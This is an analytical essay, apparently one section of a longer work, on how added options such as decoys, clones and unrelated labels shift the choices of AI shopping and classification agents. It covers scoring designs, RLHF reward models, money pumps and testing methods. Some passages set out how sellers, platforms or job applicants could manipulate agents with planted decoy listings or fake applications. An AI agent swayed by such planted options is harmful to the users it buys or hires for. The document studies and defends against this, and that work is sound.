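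Neither experiment adds or removes a product, so neither shows whether reasoning protects an agent from decoys. Reasoning could weaken or strengthen a decoy's effect. An agent that compares the laptops step by step may notice that the $1,200 decoy is worse than A in every respect, discard it, and compare only A and B. Or it may count A's advantage over the decoy in price and battery life as a reason to choose A. The second possibility deserves a test because, in Halimeh and colleagues' shop, reasoning weakened the effect of the cue that contained no argument and strengthened the effect of the one that did.

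## How the scoring method creates or removes menu dependence

If a developer shows the agent one laptop at a time and asks for a score out of 100, the $1,200 decoy can't affect laptop A's score, because the agent never sees the two together. If the agent instead reads the whole page in one prompt, any listing can affect how it rates the others. The developer's choice between these methods largely determines whether decoys can have an effect, but scoring laptops separately also has drawbacks.

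### Scoring options alone or together

*Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of scoring function. A function U(x) scores each option from its own description, so the choice between two options cannot depend on a third. A chooser that reacts to the menu needs a function U(x, C), where C is the set of other options. In one of the paper's examples, option a scores 1.1 and option b scores 0.8 when the third option is c. When the third option is d, a scores 0.7 and b scores 0.9, so the preference reverses.

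Many systems score options separately and then use softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. If s(x) is the score of x, the odds of A to B are

e^(s(A) − s(B)),

whatever else is on the menu. Such a system obeys Luce's rule by construction, including its wrong answer about clones.

If an agent always picks the option with the highest score, adding a copy of B doesn't affect whether it picks A, because the copy can beat A only if B can. But the copy does matter if scores vary between calls. Suppose A and B are equally good and the agent scores every listing in a separate noisy call. Two listings of B get two chances at a high score, so the agent picks A only a third of the time instead of half. To prevent this, the agent should score each product once and reuse the score, which means it has to recognise copies.

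### The Jev study

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a commercial system called Jev. A customer sends Jev a text, a question and a list of options, and it returns a probability for each option. The researchers registered their hypotheses and fixed their materials before making 284,463 calls, then made 15,000 more to check that the system hadn't changed.

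Jev's task was to pick the right label for requests to a bank, requests to a general assistant, and news articles, not to buy anything. For each text, the researchers compared the correct label with its *rival*, the wrong label that Jev had rated most plausible in a preliminary run. They measured shifts in the odds between the two labels only on the 647 of the 2,500 texts where both had a probability of at least 5%.

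Jev often gives slightly different answers to identical calls, so the odds would appear to move even if an added label had no effect. To correct for this, the researchers ran every menu twice. Let Δ be the change in the logarithm of the odds when a label is added, and let n₂ and n₃ be the differences between the two runs of the short menu and of the long one. The average of

Δ² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2

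over many texts estimates the square of the systematic shift. Suppose the added label does nothing and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then Δ² averages 0.02, the correction also averages 0.02, and the estimate is zero, as it should be.

The table shows the results of adding a third label to the correct one and its rival. The first two columns of figures cover the two sets of requests, and the last covers only the banking requests.

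| Added label | Typical change in odds, in either direction | Average change in odds towards the correct label | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 1.2 to 1.3 times | +5% | 5.6% |
| Random, from the same set | 1.2 times | +3% | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 1.3 to 1.4 times | +1% | 5.3% |
| Similar to the rival | 1.3 to 1.4 times | +10% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 1.5 to 1.7 times | +43% | 14.7% |

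Every kind of added label moved the odds by more than chance would explain. Repeating the same call changed the top choice about 1% of the time.

Rajput and colleagues tested Luce's condition and left regularity for later work, but their result for unrelated labels applies to both. An unrelated label received only about 0.1% of the probability, so the typical shift in the odds after adding one would raise one of two evenly matched labels from 50% to 55%. That increase also breaks regularity, as with Buchanan and Foster's inferior portfolio.

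A label similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival, which is the similarity effect. The researchers also treat this as evidence against an attraction effect, but labels have no attributes like price or battery life, so none of them could be a decoy.

### Between two models of clones

The paraphrases made it possible to test Luce's rule against *elimination by aspects*, a model Amos Tversky proposed in 1972. In Tversky's model, the chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. A paraphrase has the same features as the original, so the chooser keeps or discards both together, and they split the original's share. The table gives average probabilities, with the predictions calculated from the answers Jev gave before the paraphrase was added to the menu.

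| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66% | 34% | – |
| After, predicted by Luce's rule | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| After, predicted by elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| After, observed | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as a user would want. A paraphrase can be a worse name for the same thing, so the uneven split between the rival and its paraphrase is less of a fault than it looks.

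The distortion grew as the menu got longer. With unrelated labels, the odds typically changed by a factor of 1.3 with four options, 2 with 32 and 2.8 with 255. A factor of 2.8 would move a probability of 70% to about 46% or 86%, depending on the direction. Accuracy fell from 85% with two options to 81% with 255. Extra labels from the same subject did less harm.

The researchers compared Jev with two smaller systems on the 647 texts, using 283 of them for the long menus. The first, Kev-4B, scores each label separately and then normalises the scores. The second, a *prompt readout*, lists all the labels in a prompt to a Qwen model and takes the probability of each label's name as its score.

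| | Jev | Kev-4B | Prompt readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change in odds from one added label | 1.2 to 1.7 times | 1.01 to 1.03 times | 2 to 3 times |
| Correct with 2 labels | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Correct with 255 labels, unrelated ones added | 63% | 58% | 50% |

Kev-4B ignored added labels almost entirely, but it handled paraphrases badly, much as Luce's rule predicts. It also lost the most accuracy on long menus. Rajput and colleagues say this happened because every wrong label takes a share of the probability, but dividing the probability doesn't change which label ranks first. More likely, accuracy fell because each extra label was another chance for a wrong one to score highest.

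### What separate scoring costs

The three systems differ in more than how they score, so the better test of separate scoring used Jev alone. The researchers asked it one yes/no question per label and took the label with the highest probability of "yes". Adding labels changed the ratio between two labels' scores by no more than about 2%. But this method picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than giving Jev the whole list. With 128 labels, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 85% when Jev saw the whole list.

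Ties explain little of the loss, since the gap is still 6.9 points if every tie counts as correct. A likelier reason is that "yes" can be a reasonable answer for several labels. A customer who writes that a new card hasn't come may be asking about delivery times or reporting a lost card, and choosing between those labels requires comparing them. This fits the argument by Howes and colleagues that comparisons contain information that separate ratings lack.

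The 8.7-point figure doesn't carry over to shopping. A bank request has a correct label that stays the same whatever else is on the list, and the researchers could check answers against it. There is no such label for the best laptop. But laptops have exact prices and battery lives, so if the user has said what an hour of battery life is worth, code can score each laptop separately with no loss.

The evidence is mixed for hiring and other tasks that need judgement. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known qualifications added or removed. Scores out of 100 reflected these changes better than pass/fail verdicts did. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first.

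*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences between texts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. However, separate scores can be too coarse to tell responses apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of response pairs received identical scores, and direct comparison recovered differences the ties had hidden. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that pairwise prompts beat separate scoring by more than 10% on average in document search.

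Sometimes a tie is the accurate result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that models that scored two responses almost equally still picked a winner when forced to choose, and often picked the other one when asked again. An employer's agent could pass tied candidates to a person.

A model's answer to one question may depend on the other questions in the same prompt. Adding up to 128 other questions to a call left Jev's answers practically unchanged. But *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that language models rating a business on ten criteria often gave different scores when asked about all ten together. A developer using an ordinary language model should therefore score each laptop in its own call.

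### Removing dominated options and averaging over orders

If the agent has to see several laptops at once, code can first delete every laptop that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. This removes the $1,200 decoy before the model reads the page. Models can often rule out such options themselves when the attributes are numbers. Buchanan and Foster's models did so in every two-option test where one portfolio dominated the other.

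The filter keeps extreme options and decoys with one small advantage, such as a slightly better webcam. It also removes fewer options as the number of attributes grows, which *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) notes is a problem for flights and other products with many features. If 50 laptops had independent random attributes, an average of 4.5 would remain with two attributes, 11 with three and 28 with five.

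Filtering can even create a violation of regularity if the agent then chooses at random from the remaining options. Suppose the page lists B, the $1,200 decoy and another laptop at $1,150 with a 15-hour battery. None of the three dominates another, so an agent that picks each with equal probability buys B a third of the time. If A is added, it dominates the other two, so the filter removes them and the agent buys B half the time. An agent that ranks the remaining laptops by a fixed score avoids this.

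Averaging over orders addresses position effects but not menu dependence. Valkanova and Yordanov used every order and still found attraction effects, and Rajput and colleagues balanced the order of the two main labels. Eight products can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so testers often use only the eight rotations, which put each product in each position once. *Maya a1* (2026) does this for short menus. Rotations still leave most options next to the same neighbours. Averaging can also make answers more consistent without making them better. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that averaging an order with its reverse made answers more consistent partly by settling on the same wrong option.

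(A warning in the prompt is cheaper than any of these, but it didn't reliably help Valkanova and Yordanov's recruiters.)

### Pairwise contests

When an agent compares laptops two at a time, a decoy can't affect its verdict on A and B, but it can affect the final choice when the agent combines the verdicts. Suppose B beats A in 55% of runs, so the agent buys B when those are the only two laptops. A always beats the decoy, because that comparison is easy, while B beats it only 70% of the time. Adding the decoy therefore gives A an average win rate of 72.5% and B 62.5%, so an agent that adds up wins buys A.

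Many researchers combine pairwise verdicts by fitting a score for each option with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is Luce's rule for menus of two. This doesn't solve the problem. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the usual way of fitting the model ranks options in the same order as their average win rates, so A would still come first.

A better rule is to buy the laptop that beats each of the others more than half the time. B passes this test with or without the decoy. A laptop that beats everything on a long page also beats everything on a shorter version that still includes it, as contraction consistency requires. The rule gives no answer when the verdicts form a cycle, as they sometimes did when Pokharel and colleagues had models compare patients. It also requires many comparisons, since 50 laptops need 1,225, or 2,450 if the agent compares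 each pair in both orders.

### Asking for a utility function

The agent could instead estimate what each laptop is worth to the user in dollars, subtract the price and buy the one with the largest surplus. This gives a single ranking if the estimates stay fixed. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* describes a system in which a language model works from a user's description of what they want. One version produces an explicit utility function.

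Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, descriptions of what a user wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel. The models estimated the most the user would pay for an item and, given two items with prices, how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

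Suppose a model estimates that the shopper would pay $1,400 for laptop A and $1,120 for laptop B. A is priced at $1,100 and B at $800, so the surplus is $300 for A and $320 for B. If the model then compares the two directly, it should estimate that B could cost $20 more and still match A. If it instead estimates that B would have to be $30 cheaper to match A, the direct comparison favours A even though the separate estimates favour B.

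The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and searched for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. Even these values missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel test had a different design, so the larger errors don't show that hotels are harder to judge. In 48 direct comparisons per model, the two kinds of question disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of cases and clearly favoured opposite options in 2% to 12.5%.

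An agent that uses only the question about single items still has one ranking, so it satisfies contraction consistency. But an equally natural question would sometimes have produced a different ranking. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so they can't say which question comes closer to what users want, or whether people would be more consistent. An agent could ask both kinds of question and check with the user when the answers give different winners.

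### Luce's rule in training

Developers also use Luce's rule when they train language models on human preferences. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose between two responses at a time, and developers fit a *reward model* that scores each response on its own. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry, the two-option case of Luce's rule, the standard framework for learning from these choices, and notes that its assumptions often fail in practice.

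*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward model that assumes Luce's rule can favor the kind of answer fewer people want when it is trained on choices among more than two responses. Suppose 60% of people want an informative answer and 40% want a concise one, and every menu has two informative answers and one concise one. People who want information don't care which of the two they get, so each informative answer receives 30% of the choices and the concise one receives 40%. The model therefore scores the concise answer higher. If every menu had one answer of each kind, it would score the informative answer higher.

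They prove a more general result for two groups of people who each care only about the kind of answer. Let z be the share of the popular kind among the responses that the language model writes for the menus. When each menu has three responses, their condition simplifies so that training drives out the popular kind if the share of people who prefer it is below

(1 + z) / 3.

If the model already writes the popular kind 90% of the time, even a 63% majority is too small to keep it doing so. This is a perverse incentive, because the required majority rises as the model gives people what they want more often.

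The same failure appeared in an experiment on whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for the human choosers, and it picked GPT-4's informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted about 70% of new choices correctly when trained on pairs, but did worse than chance when trained on menus with three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. In those menus, the three informative answers split the 70% between them, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the concise one.

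Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a long menu into several pairwise ones. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, fails in their three-answer example. The concise answer would beat each informative one 40 times for every 30 losses, which gives the same wrong scores as before. Asking people to rank all three answers would work, since 60% would put both informative answers above the concise one.

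Training on pairs is safer, but unbalanced data can still distort the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding near-copies of a response can change the scores of the others when people's tastes differ. They trained reward models on descriptions of Paris, with a language model simulating three types of reader. Descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. Their remedy, which gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, kept the scores roughly stable. They don't claim that copies are this influential in real training data.

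Pairwise choices also hide the differences between people that cause these problems. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they cannot on their own reveal how many types of people are in a mixed group, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

A trained reward model scores each response alone, so adding a third response can't change how it ranks the other two. The menus used in training may still have distorted both scores. This doesn't show that reward training makes shopping agents prone to decoys, and experiments by Itzhak and colleagues on models before and after tuning gave mixed results.

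### Models that represent the menu's influence

Instead of assuming that context doesn't matter, a developer can estimate how much it does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, present a neural network that divides an option's utility into separate parts:

u(x, M) = v(x) + (effects of each other option on x) + (effects of each pair of other options on x) + …

Softmax turns the utilities into probabilities. A decoy that makes its target more attractive has a positive effect on it. In the similarity effect, an option has a negative effect on the option it resembles. In the compromise effect, two extreme options jointly have a positive effect on the one between them. The developer sets how many options can act together. Without any of these effects, the model reduces to Luce's rule.

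DeepHalo predicted people's choices better than models without context effects. On 81,086 trips in London, it gave people's actual mode of travel a geometric mean probability of 53%, compared with 51% for a neural random utility model. For hotel bookings on Expedia, with up to 38 options, the figures were 8.0% and 7.6%. The gains are modest, and because the menus weren't randomly assigned, some of the apparent context effects may reflect differences between the people who saw each menu.

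A model like this suits an agent that copies its user, because it can predict how the user would respond to a particular page. A developer who wants to correct for context effects can't simply delete them and rank the laptops by v(x), because choices don't reveal v(x) separately from those effects. For two laptops, A and B, the simplest quantity that Zhang and colleagues can recover is the difference in utility when only those two are on the menu. Using that difference to rank the laptops assumes that the user's choice from {A, B} is undistorted.

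## What sellers and applicants can gain by adding options

If an agent's choice between two laptops depends on whether a third is listed, anyone who can add a listing to the page can influence what it buys. Philosophers and economists usually make the argument from exploitation with a money pump, in which a trader exploits the agent through a series of swaps, but a seller needs to add only one listing.

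### Trading in circles

Suppose the shopper's agent chooses B from {A, B} and A from {A, B, D}, where D is the $1,200 decoy. The agent owns B, and a trader offers it two swaps.

1. The trader offers A or D in exchange for B and $5. The menu is {A, B, D}, so the agent pays and takes A.
2. The trader withdraws D and offers B in exchange for A and $5. The menu is {A, B}, so the agent pays and takes B.

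The agent owns B again but is $10 poorer, and the trader can start over. This works for any fee smaller than the amount the agent would pay to get the option it prefers on each menu.

The best-known money pump uses three options that the chooser ranks in a circle. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic prefers a full professorship to an associate one, the associate professorship to an assistant one, and the assistant professorship, which pays more, to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, which leave the academic with the original contract and $60 less. The shopping agent's preferences don't form a circle, because when offered two options at a time it prefers B to A, A to D and B to D. Its preference between A and B changes only when D is also on the menu.

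An agent that knows the trader's plan can avoid losing money. It predicts that if it accepted the first swap, it would pay to get B back in the second step and end up with B and $10 less, so it refuses the swap and keeps B.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight stops the standard pump, but describes another in which the exploiter asks for payment first. In a version adapted to our agent, the trader says that tomorrow it will show all three laptops and offer a free swap of B for A, but that it will cancel this offer for $5 today. The agent predicts that it would take A tomorrow, so it sees today's choice as one between A and B with a $5 fee. It prefers B when choosing between only two laptops, so it pays, although it could have kept B for nothing by turning down tomorrow's swap. The adaptation has a weakness, because D is still available if the agent refuses to pay. An agent that counts D as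 part of today's menu would prefer A and keep its $5.

The agent could also plan to keep B and refuse every trade. Gustafsson objects that following this plan means choosing against one's own preference when a trade is offered. Letting the agent bind itself in advance would add an option that the original problem did not include. These are good objections if the question is whether the agent's preferences are rational, and Gustafsson says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. Users, however, care how likely this is, and few shops swap laptops back and forth for a fee. A developer can also add a rule that the agent never pays to reverse a trade.

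An agent can also avoid money pumps without obeying the axioms. In *On money pumps* (2001), Cubitt and Sugden show that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Loomes and Sugden found a similar result in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987) for people who consider how much they would regret passing up the alternatives. Such a person may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, but nobody can exploit this to bankrupt them.

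### One extra listing

In *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, Quiggin (1994) showed that a simple non-manipulability condition is enough to determine the form of regret theory for menus of any size. This condition comes closer to a shopper's problem because a seller can manipulate a menu without trading with the agent repeatedly or knowing what it will do next.

Suppose one seller offers A, another offers B, and the agent buys each half the time. A's seller lists the decoy, and A's share rises to 60%. If m is the seller's margin on A, and v is what a laptop is worth to the user minus its price, then on an average visit

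the seller gains 0.1 × m, and users lose 0.1 × (v(B) − v(A)).

With a margin of $200, the seller gains $20 per visit. Users lose nothing if A and B are equally good for them, $2 per visit if B is $20 better, and $10 per visit if B is $100 better. If A is the better laptop, the decoy helps them.

A 10-point shift is less likely when one laptop is clearly better, as Farmer and colleagues found with people. The table allows for this because it is based on the assumption that each $50 of advantage for B multiplies the odds of choosing B over A by 2.7. The decoy is assumed to multiply the odds of choosing A over B by 1.5, about as much as a $20 price cut on A would.

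| B is better by | A's share without, then with the decoy | Seller gains per visit | Users lose per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50%, then 60% | $20.00 | $0 |
| $50 | 27%, then 36% | $17.30 | $4.30 |
| $100 | 12%, then 17% | $9.90 | $5.00 |
| $200 | 1.8%, then 2.7% | $1.80 | $1.80 |

As the gap in quality between the two laptops widens, the users' loss grows at first, then shrinks because the agent makes fewer mistakes. The seller gains most when the laptops are equally good, which is when users have the least reason to complain. The other seller still has reason to complain, because it loses every sale that A gains.

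These figures assume that nobody buys the decoy. In the first section's example, A's share of purchases rose 12 points and the decoy took 2%. If, as before, B is worth $20 more than A and $200 more than the decoy, the shift to A costs users an average of $2.40 per visit, and purchases of the decoy cost them another $4.

Regularity would stop A's seller from gaining sales of A this way, but a seller could still gain by listing the same laptop twice. If an agent follows Luce's rule, a second listing of B would raise B's combined share by 17 points, which makes that agent easier to exploit with a copy than the agent above is with a decoy.

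### Sellers who have tried it

Some sellers already add decoys. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, studied a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. A typical artist might offer plans at 300 and 500 yen, then add one at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. They encouraged randomly chosen artists to create such a plan, and found that adding one significantly increased sales. The added plan may not have been a pure decoy, though, because fans can have a good reason to pay more for the same rewards if they want to support an artist.

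Wu and Cosguner (*Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, 2020) estimate that the decoy effect raised an online diamond retailer's gross profit by 14.3%. In their model, shoppers notice only 11% to 25% of the time that one diamond is better than another in every respect. When they do notice, the better diamond sells at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. An agent that compares every pair of listings would notice almost every time. If it reacted as these shoppers did, decoys would influence it much more than they influence shoppers.

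Sellers can also test decoys more easily on agents than on people. Testing on people means waiting for customers, but a seller can show an agent the same page hundreds of times in an afternoon. If millions of shoppers use the same model, a decoy that works on one of their agents will probably work on the rest, at least until the next update.

### A second, weaker application

Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a biased recruiting agent gives applicants a reason to submit a fake application alongside their real one. The fake only has to be similar to the real one and slightly worse.

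Suppose two nurses each have a total of nine years of relevant experience and an even chance of getting a job. If one adds a fake applicant with seven years, that nurse's chance rises to 60% and the other's falls to 40%. If the other nurse does the same, both chances return to 50%. Each does better by adding a fake applicant whatever the other does, so both have a reason to cheat, even though neither gains if both do. The employer now has four applications instead of two, and the average experience has fallen from nine years to eight. Valkanova and Yordanov warn that fake applicants can enlarge the pool in this way while making it look less qualified on average.

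Employers may have trouble catching decoy applicants, because they usually check identity and references only for the person they are about to hire, and a decoy is not meant to be hired. Comparing applications for near-copies would catch careless cheats, but could also flag an honest applicant who forgot to withdraw an old CV.

The employer loses little if the two nurses are equally good, but the honest nurse's chance of getting the job still falls by ten percentage points. The loss to the agent's user is therefore too narrow a measure of harm in hiring.

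### When the platform also gains

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a market where a platform and six sellers can all exploit a shopping agent. The agent gives each product a score of

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses,

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The bonuses represent the agent's biases. First place on the page adds 1.30, a badge adds 1.20, and a persuasive description adds up to 1.50. A decoy adds 0.40, which would turn an even choice between two products into 60:40. The simulation doesn't put an extra product on the page. The platform switches the decoy bonus on, and the seller with the highest bid receives it.

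The platform also decides how much bids count in the ranking, and earns money when a seller that bid makes a sale. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating. Affonso calls the result vertical tacit collusion, because firms at different levels of the market exploit the same weakness without agreeing to. Consumer surplus here is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

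| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When everyone adapts, the platform gains 0.027 per round, but sellers' profits fall by 21.5% because they spend money competing for places. Total welfare falls by 24.6%. Consumers still lose 15.1% if they overrule the agent half the time and pick the best product themselves.

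Decoys contribute almost nothing to these losses. Consumers lose 29.4% when position effects are the agent's only bias, and nothing when decoys are. This may be because decoys are expensive in the model, whereas a real seller can list an inferior laptop for almost nothing. In the model, a seller has to outbid the others to get a decoy, and each level of its bid costs it 0.30 per sale, while no seller's margin is above 0.34.

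Position probably matters more in practice. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents bought from other AI agents in a simulated market, and the buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did.

The 37.1% figure depends heavily on the baseline, in which the platform puts the best product first and, judging by the numbers, also gives it the badge. The agent's biases therefore lead it to the best product. According to the model's formulas, an agent with no biases would choose almost at random because it gives quality and price so little weight. Consumers would then get a surplus of about 0.14, less than they get from the biased agent when everyone exploits it.

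Affonso also reports that the joint harm is more than double the sum of the separate effects, but the platform-only result is a poor basis for that comparison. The platform earns money only from bids, and the sellers never bid in that condition, so it has no revenue to learn from. Just removing the badge from the best product would reduce the surplus to about 0.22. The simulation is better evidence that a suggestible agent depends on whoever arranges the page than of how much consumers would lose.

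### Who added the option?

The defence from information depends on a menu being evidence about the options on it, as when frog legs on the menu suggested to the diner that the restaurant was good. But once diners order steak wherever they see frog legs, a bad restaurant that makes more money on steak has a reason to add frog legs to its menu. If bad restaurants list frog legs as often as good ones do, the probability that a restaurant is good stays at 50% whether or not frog legs are on the menu.

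An agent should therefore ask who added an option and whether they gain if it changes the agent's choice. Suppose the $1,200 laptop appears next to A and B. If A's seller listed it, the agent should ignore it when choosing between A and B, because the seller would have wanted to list it whether or not A was a good buy. If an unconnected shop listed it, the listing is weak evidence that A's price is reasonable for its battery life. If the user sent a link to it, the agent doesn't need to give it less weight, since the user has no reason to mislead the agent.

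The agent should discount an option in this way only when the option would otherwise help whoever added it. The agent can still count an implausible listing, such as the $300 laptop with the 60-hour battery, against the seller who posted it, since no seller gains by looking unreliable.

Sellers can hide their involvement, for instance by listing the decoy through a second shop. An agent that can't tell who is behind a listing can look for signs that people buy the product, such as verified reviews, because a decoy isn't meant to sell. It can also build its own menu from several shops. This protects the user when a platform leaves options out as well as when sellers add them. For example, a platform may omit a laptop that would make the one it favours look poor.

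### The cost of distrust

An agent that ignores every range of products gets worse results than it could when sellers are honest. In the diner's case, following the menu is worth 6.85 on average if restaurants are honest and 5.8 if bad restaurants copy the good ones, while always ordering steak is worth 6 either way. The diner therefore loses 0.85 by ignoring the menu when restaurants are honest, and 0.2 by following it when bad ones copy. A diner who has to choose between the two policies should follow the menu unless the probability of copying is above about 81%.

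Sellers' behaviour can also remain informative when everyone acts out of self-interest. A bad restaurant may not find it worthwhile to buy frog legs and pay someone who can cook them. In Kamenica's equilibrium model, the fixed costs of stocking a product help make the range informative. This reply is weaker for online listings, which cost very little, than for goods that a shop has to stock.

In Affonso's sellers-only result, consumers gain 9.6% when sellers learn to write persuasive descriptions, but the useful information comes from the platform's honest ranking, not from the sellers' effort. The result therefore gives the reply less support than it appears to. Affonso argues that better sellers earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, so effort becomes a sign of quality. But descriptions cost nothing in the paper's stated payoffs, and if all six sellers make the maximum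 effort, the formulas give a surplus of about 0.34, close to the reported 0.333. Descriptions have more effect near the top of the page, where the platform has put the best products.

An agent with independent battery tests usually doesn't have to decide whether to trust a seller's product range as evidence. When nobody has tested a product yet, the agent could give some weight to a range that was expensive to assemble and has real buyers, and none to a listing that only makes another of the seller's products look good.

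## Testing an agent in use

An outsider can test an agent for menu dependence without seeing its code. The tester gives the agent the same request many times, sometimes with an extra option, and checks whether adding that option makes the agent pick any of the original ones more often. This requires a shop where the tester controls the listings, such as ACES or ABxLab, the two systems used in the shopping experiments described earlier.

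### Building the menus

The tester first looks for pairs of options that the agent picks about equally often, because an added option has its largest effect on close choices. With laptops A and B, this may mean adjusting B's price in a pilot run until the agent buys each about half the time. The main test should measure that share again, since an even split in a small pilot can be due to chance. In a few pairs, one option should be clearly better for the stated purpose, to show whether an added option can lead the agent to choose the worse one.

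The tester then adds one option at a time.

| Added option | Laptop example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy for A | $1,200, 16 hours | A's share rises |
| Decoy for B | $850, 10 hours | B's share rises |
| Clone of B | Same laptop and price, second seller | The two listings of B together gain share |
| Extreme option | $1,500, 24 hours | A's share rises |
| Unrelated option | A $30 laptop sleeve | Either laptop's share rises |

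If A gains from both decoys and from the sleeve, the agent is probably reacting to a longer page rather than to dominance. Testers should also check that each added option is what they intended. In the study of Jev, Rajput and colleagues dropped similar labels that a reviewer judged to be plausible correct answers. They also left 69 of 2,500 paraphrases out of the main clone test because an automated measure placed them closer in meaning to the correct label than to the rival they were supposed to copy.

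The tester should start each run in a new session with the same user profile and newly shuffled listings. Short and long menus should run in random order over the same days, so that any change in the agent affects both. Running every menu in two batches shows how much the answers vary by chance, as in the noise correction for Jev. The tester should also fix the model version if the provider allows it and rerun part of the test after every update.

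Adding the extra option to the shop, and not just to a prompt, can reveal faults in how the agent searches. Suppose an agent searches the shop, opens the first two results, A and B, and buys B, the better one. A new listing with a well-chosen title then takes second place and pushes B to third. The agent now compares A with the new listing and buys A. Its final comparison was sound, and a tester who pasted the three descriptions into a prompt would find nothing wrong, but the agent as a whole has violated contraction consistency. A record of which pages the agent opened would show that the fault lies in the search step.

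### How many runs

Let p be an option's share on the short menu and q the share on the long menu that the tester wants to be able to detect. The number of runs needed on each menu is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

The factor 7.85 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting shifts in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size.

| Rise to detect | Runs per menu |
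|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 90 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |

Testing one pair with each of the five added options takes six menus, including the pair alone, or 2,310 runs at 385 per menu. Twenty pairs take 46,200 runs and give 100 comparisons, of which about five would look significant at the 5% level even if the agent ignored every added option. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which raises the requirement from 385 runs per menu to about 915. A tester who cares only about the average effect can pool the pairs and use fewer runs on each, but shifts in opposite directions may then cancel out.

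Repeated runs on one pair of products don't show how an agent treats other products. If the agent gives the same answer every time it sees the same page, the tester should use further runs to try more pairs and more orderings.

It also helps to decide before testing what would count as a pass. Rajput and colleagues set two conditions for concluding that asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each label remedied the effect of added labels without much loss of accuracy. The typical shift in log-odds had to stay below 0.10 for every kind of added label, and the data had to rule out an accuracy loss of more than two percentage points.

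### Testing regularity and Luce's rule

The simplest statistical test compares one option's share on two menus. Suppose the agent buys A in 200 of 400 runs without the decoy and in 240 of 400 with it. The difference of 10 points is 2.8 times its standard error, and chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. The tester should divide by all 400 runs, including any in which the agent bought the decoy or nothing. Counting only purchases of A and B would make A's share appear to rise whenever the decoy took purchases from B, even though regularity allows that shift.

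A test of Luce's rule compares odds instead. In the first section's clone example, adding a second listing of B changes the odds of A to the original listing of B from 1:1 to 2:1. The log odds rise by 0.69, and with 400 runs per menu the standard error is 0.16, so the test decisively rejects Luce's rule even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

Economists usually can't add or remove options, so they test Luce's rule on existing records. The best-known method comes from McFadden and Hausman (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*. The analyst fits a logit model to all the choices and then fits it again after deleting one option and everyone who chose it. If Luce's rule holds, the two fits should give the same weights apart from chance. For a single weight b, such as the value of an hour of battery life, the test statistic is

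(b without the option − b with it)² / (variance without it − variance with it).

The statistic is 5.1 for estimates of 0.29 and 0.20 with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.03. This exceeds the 5% cut-off of 3.84, so the test rejects Luce's rule.

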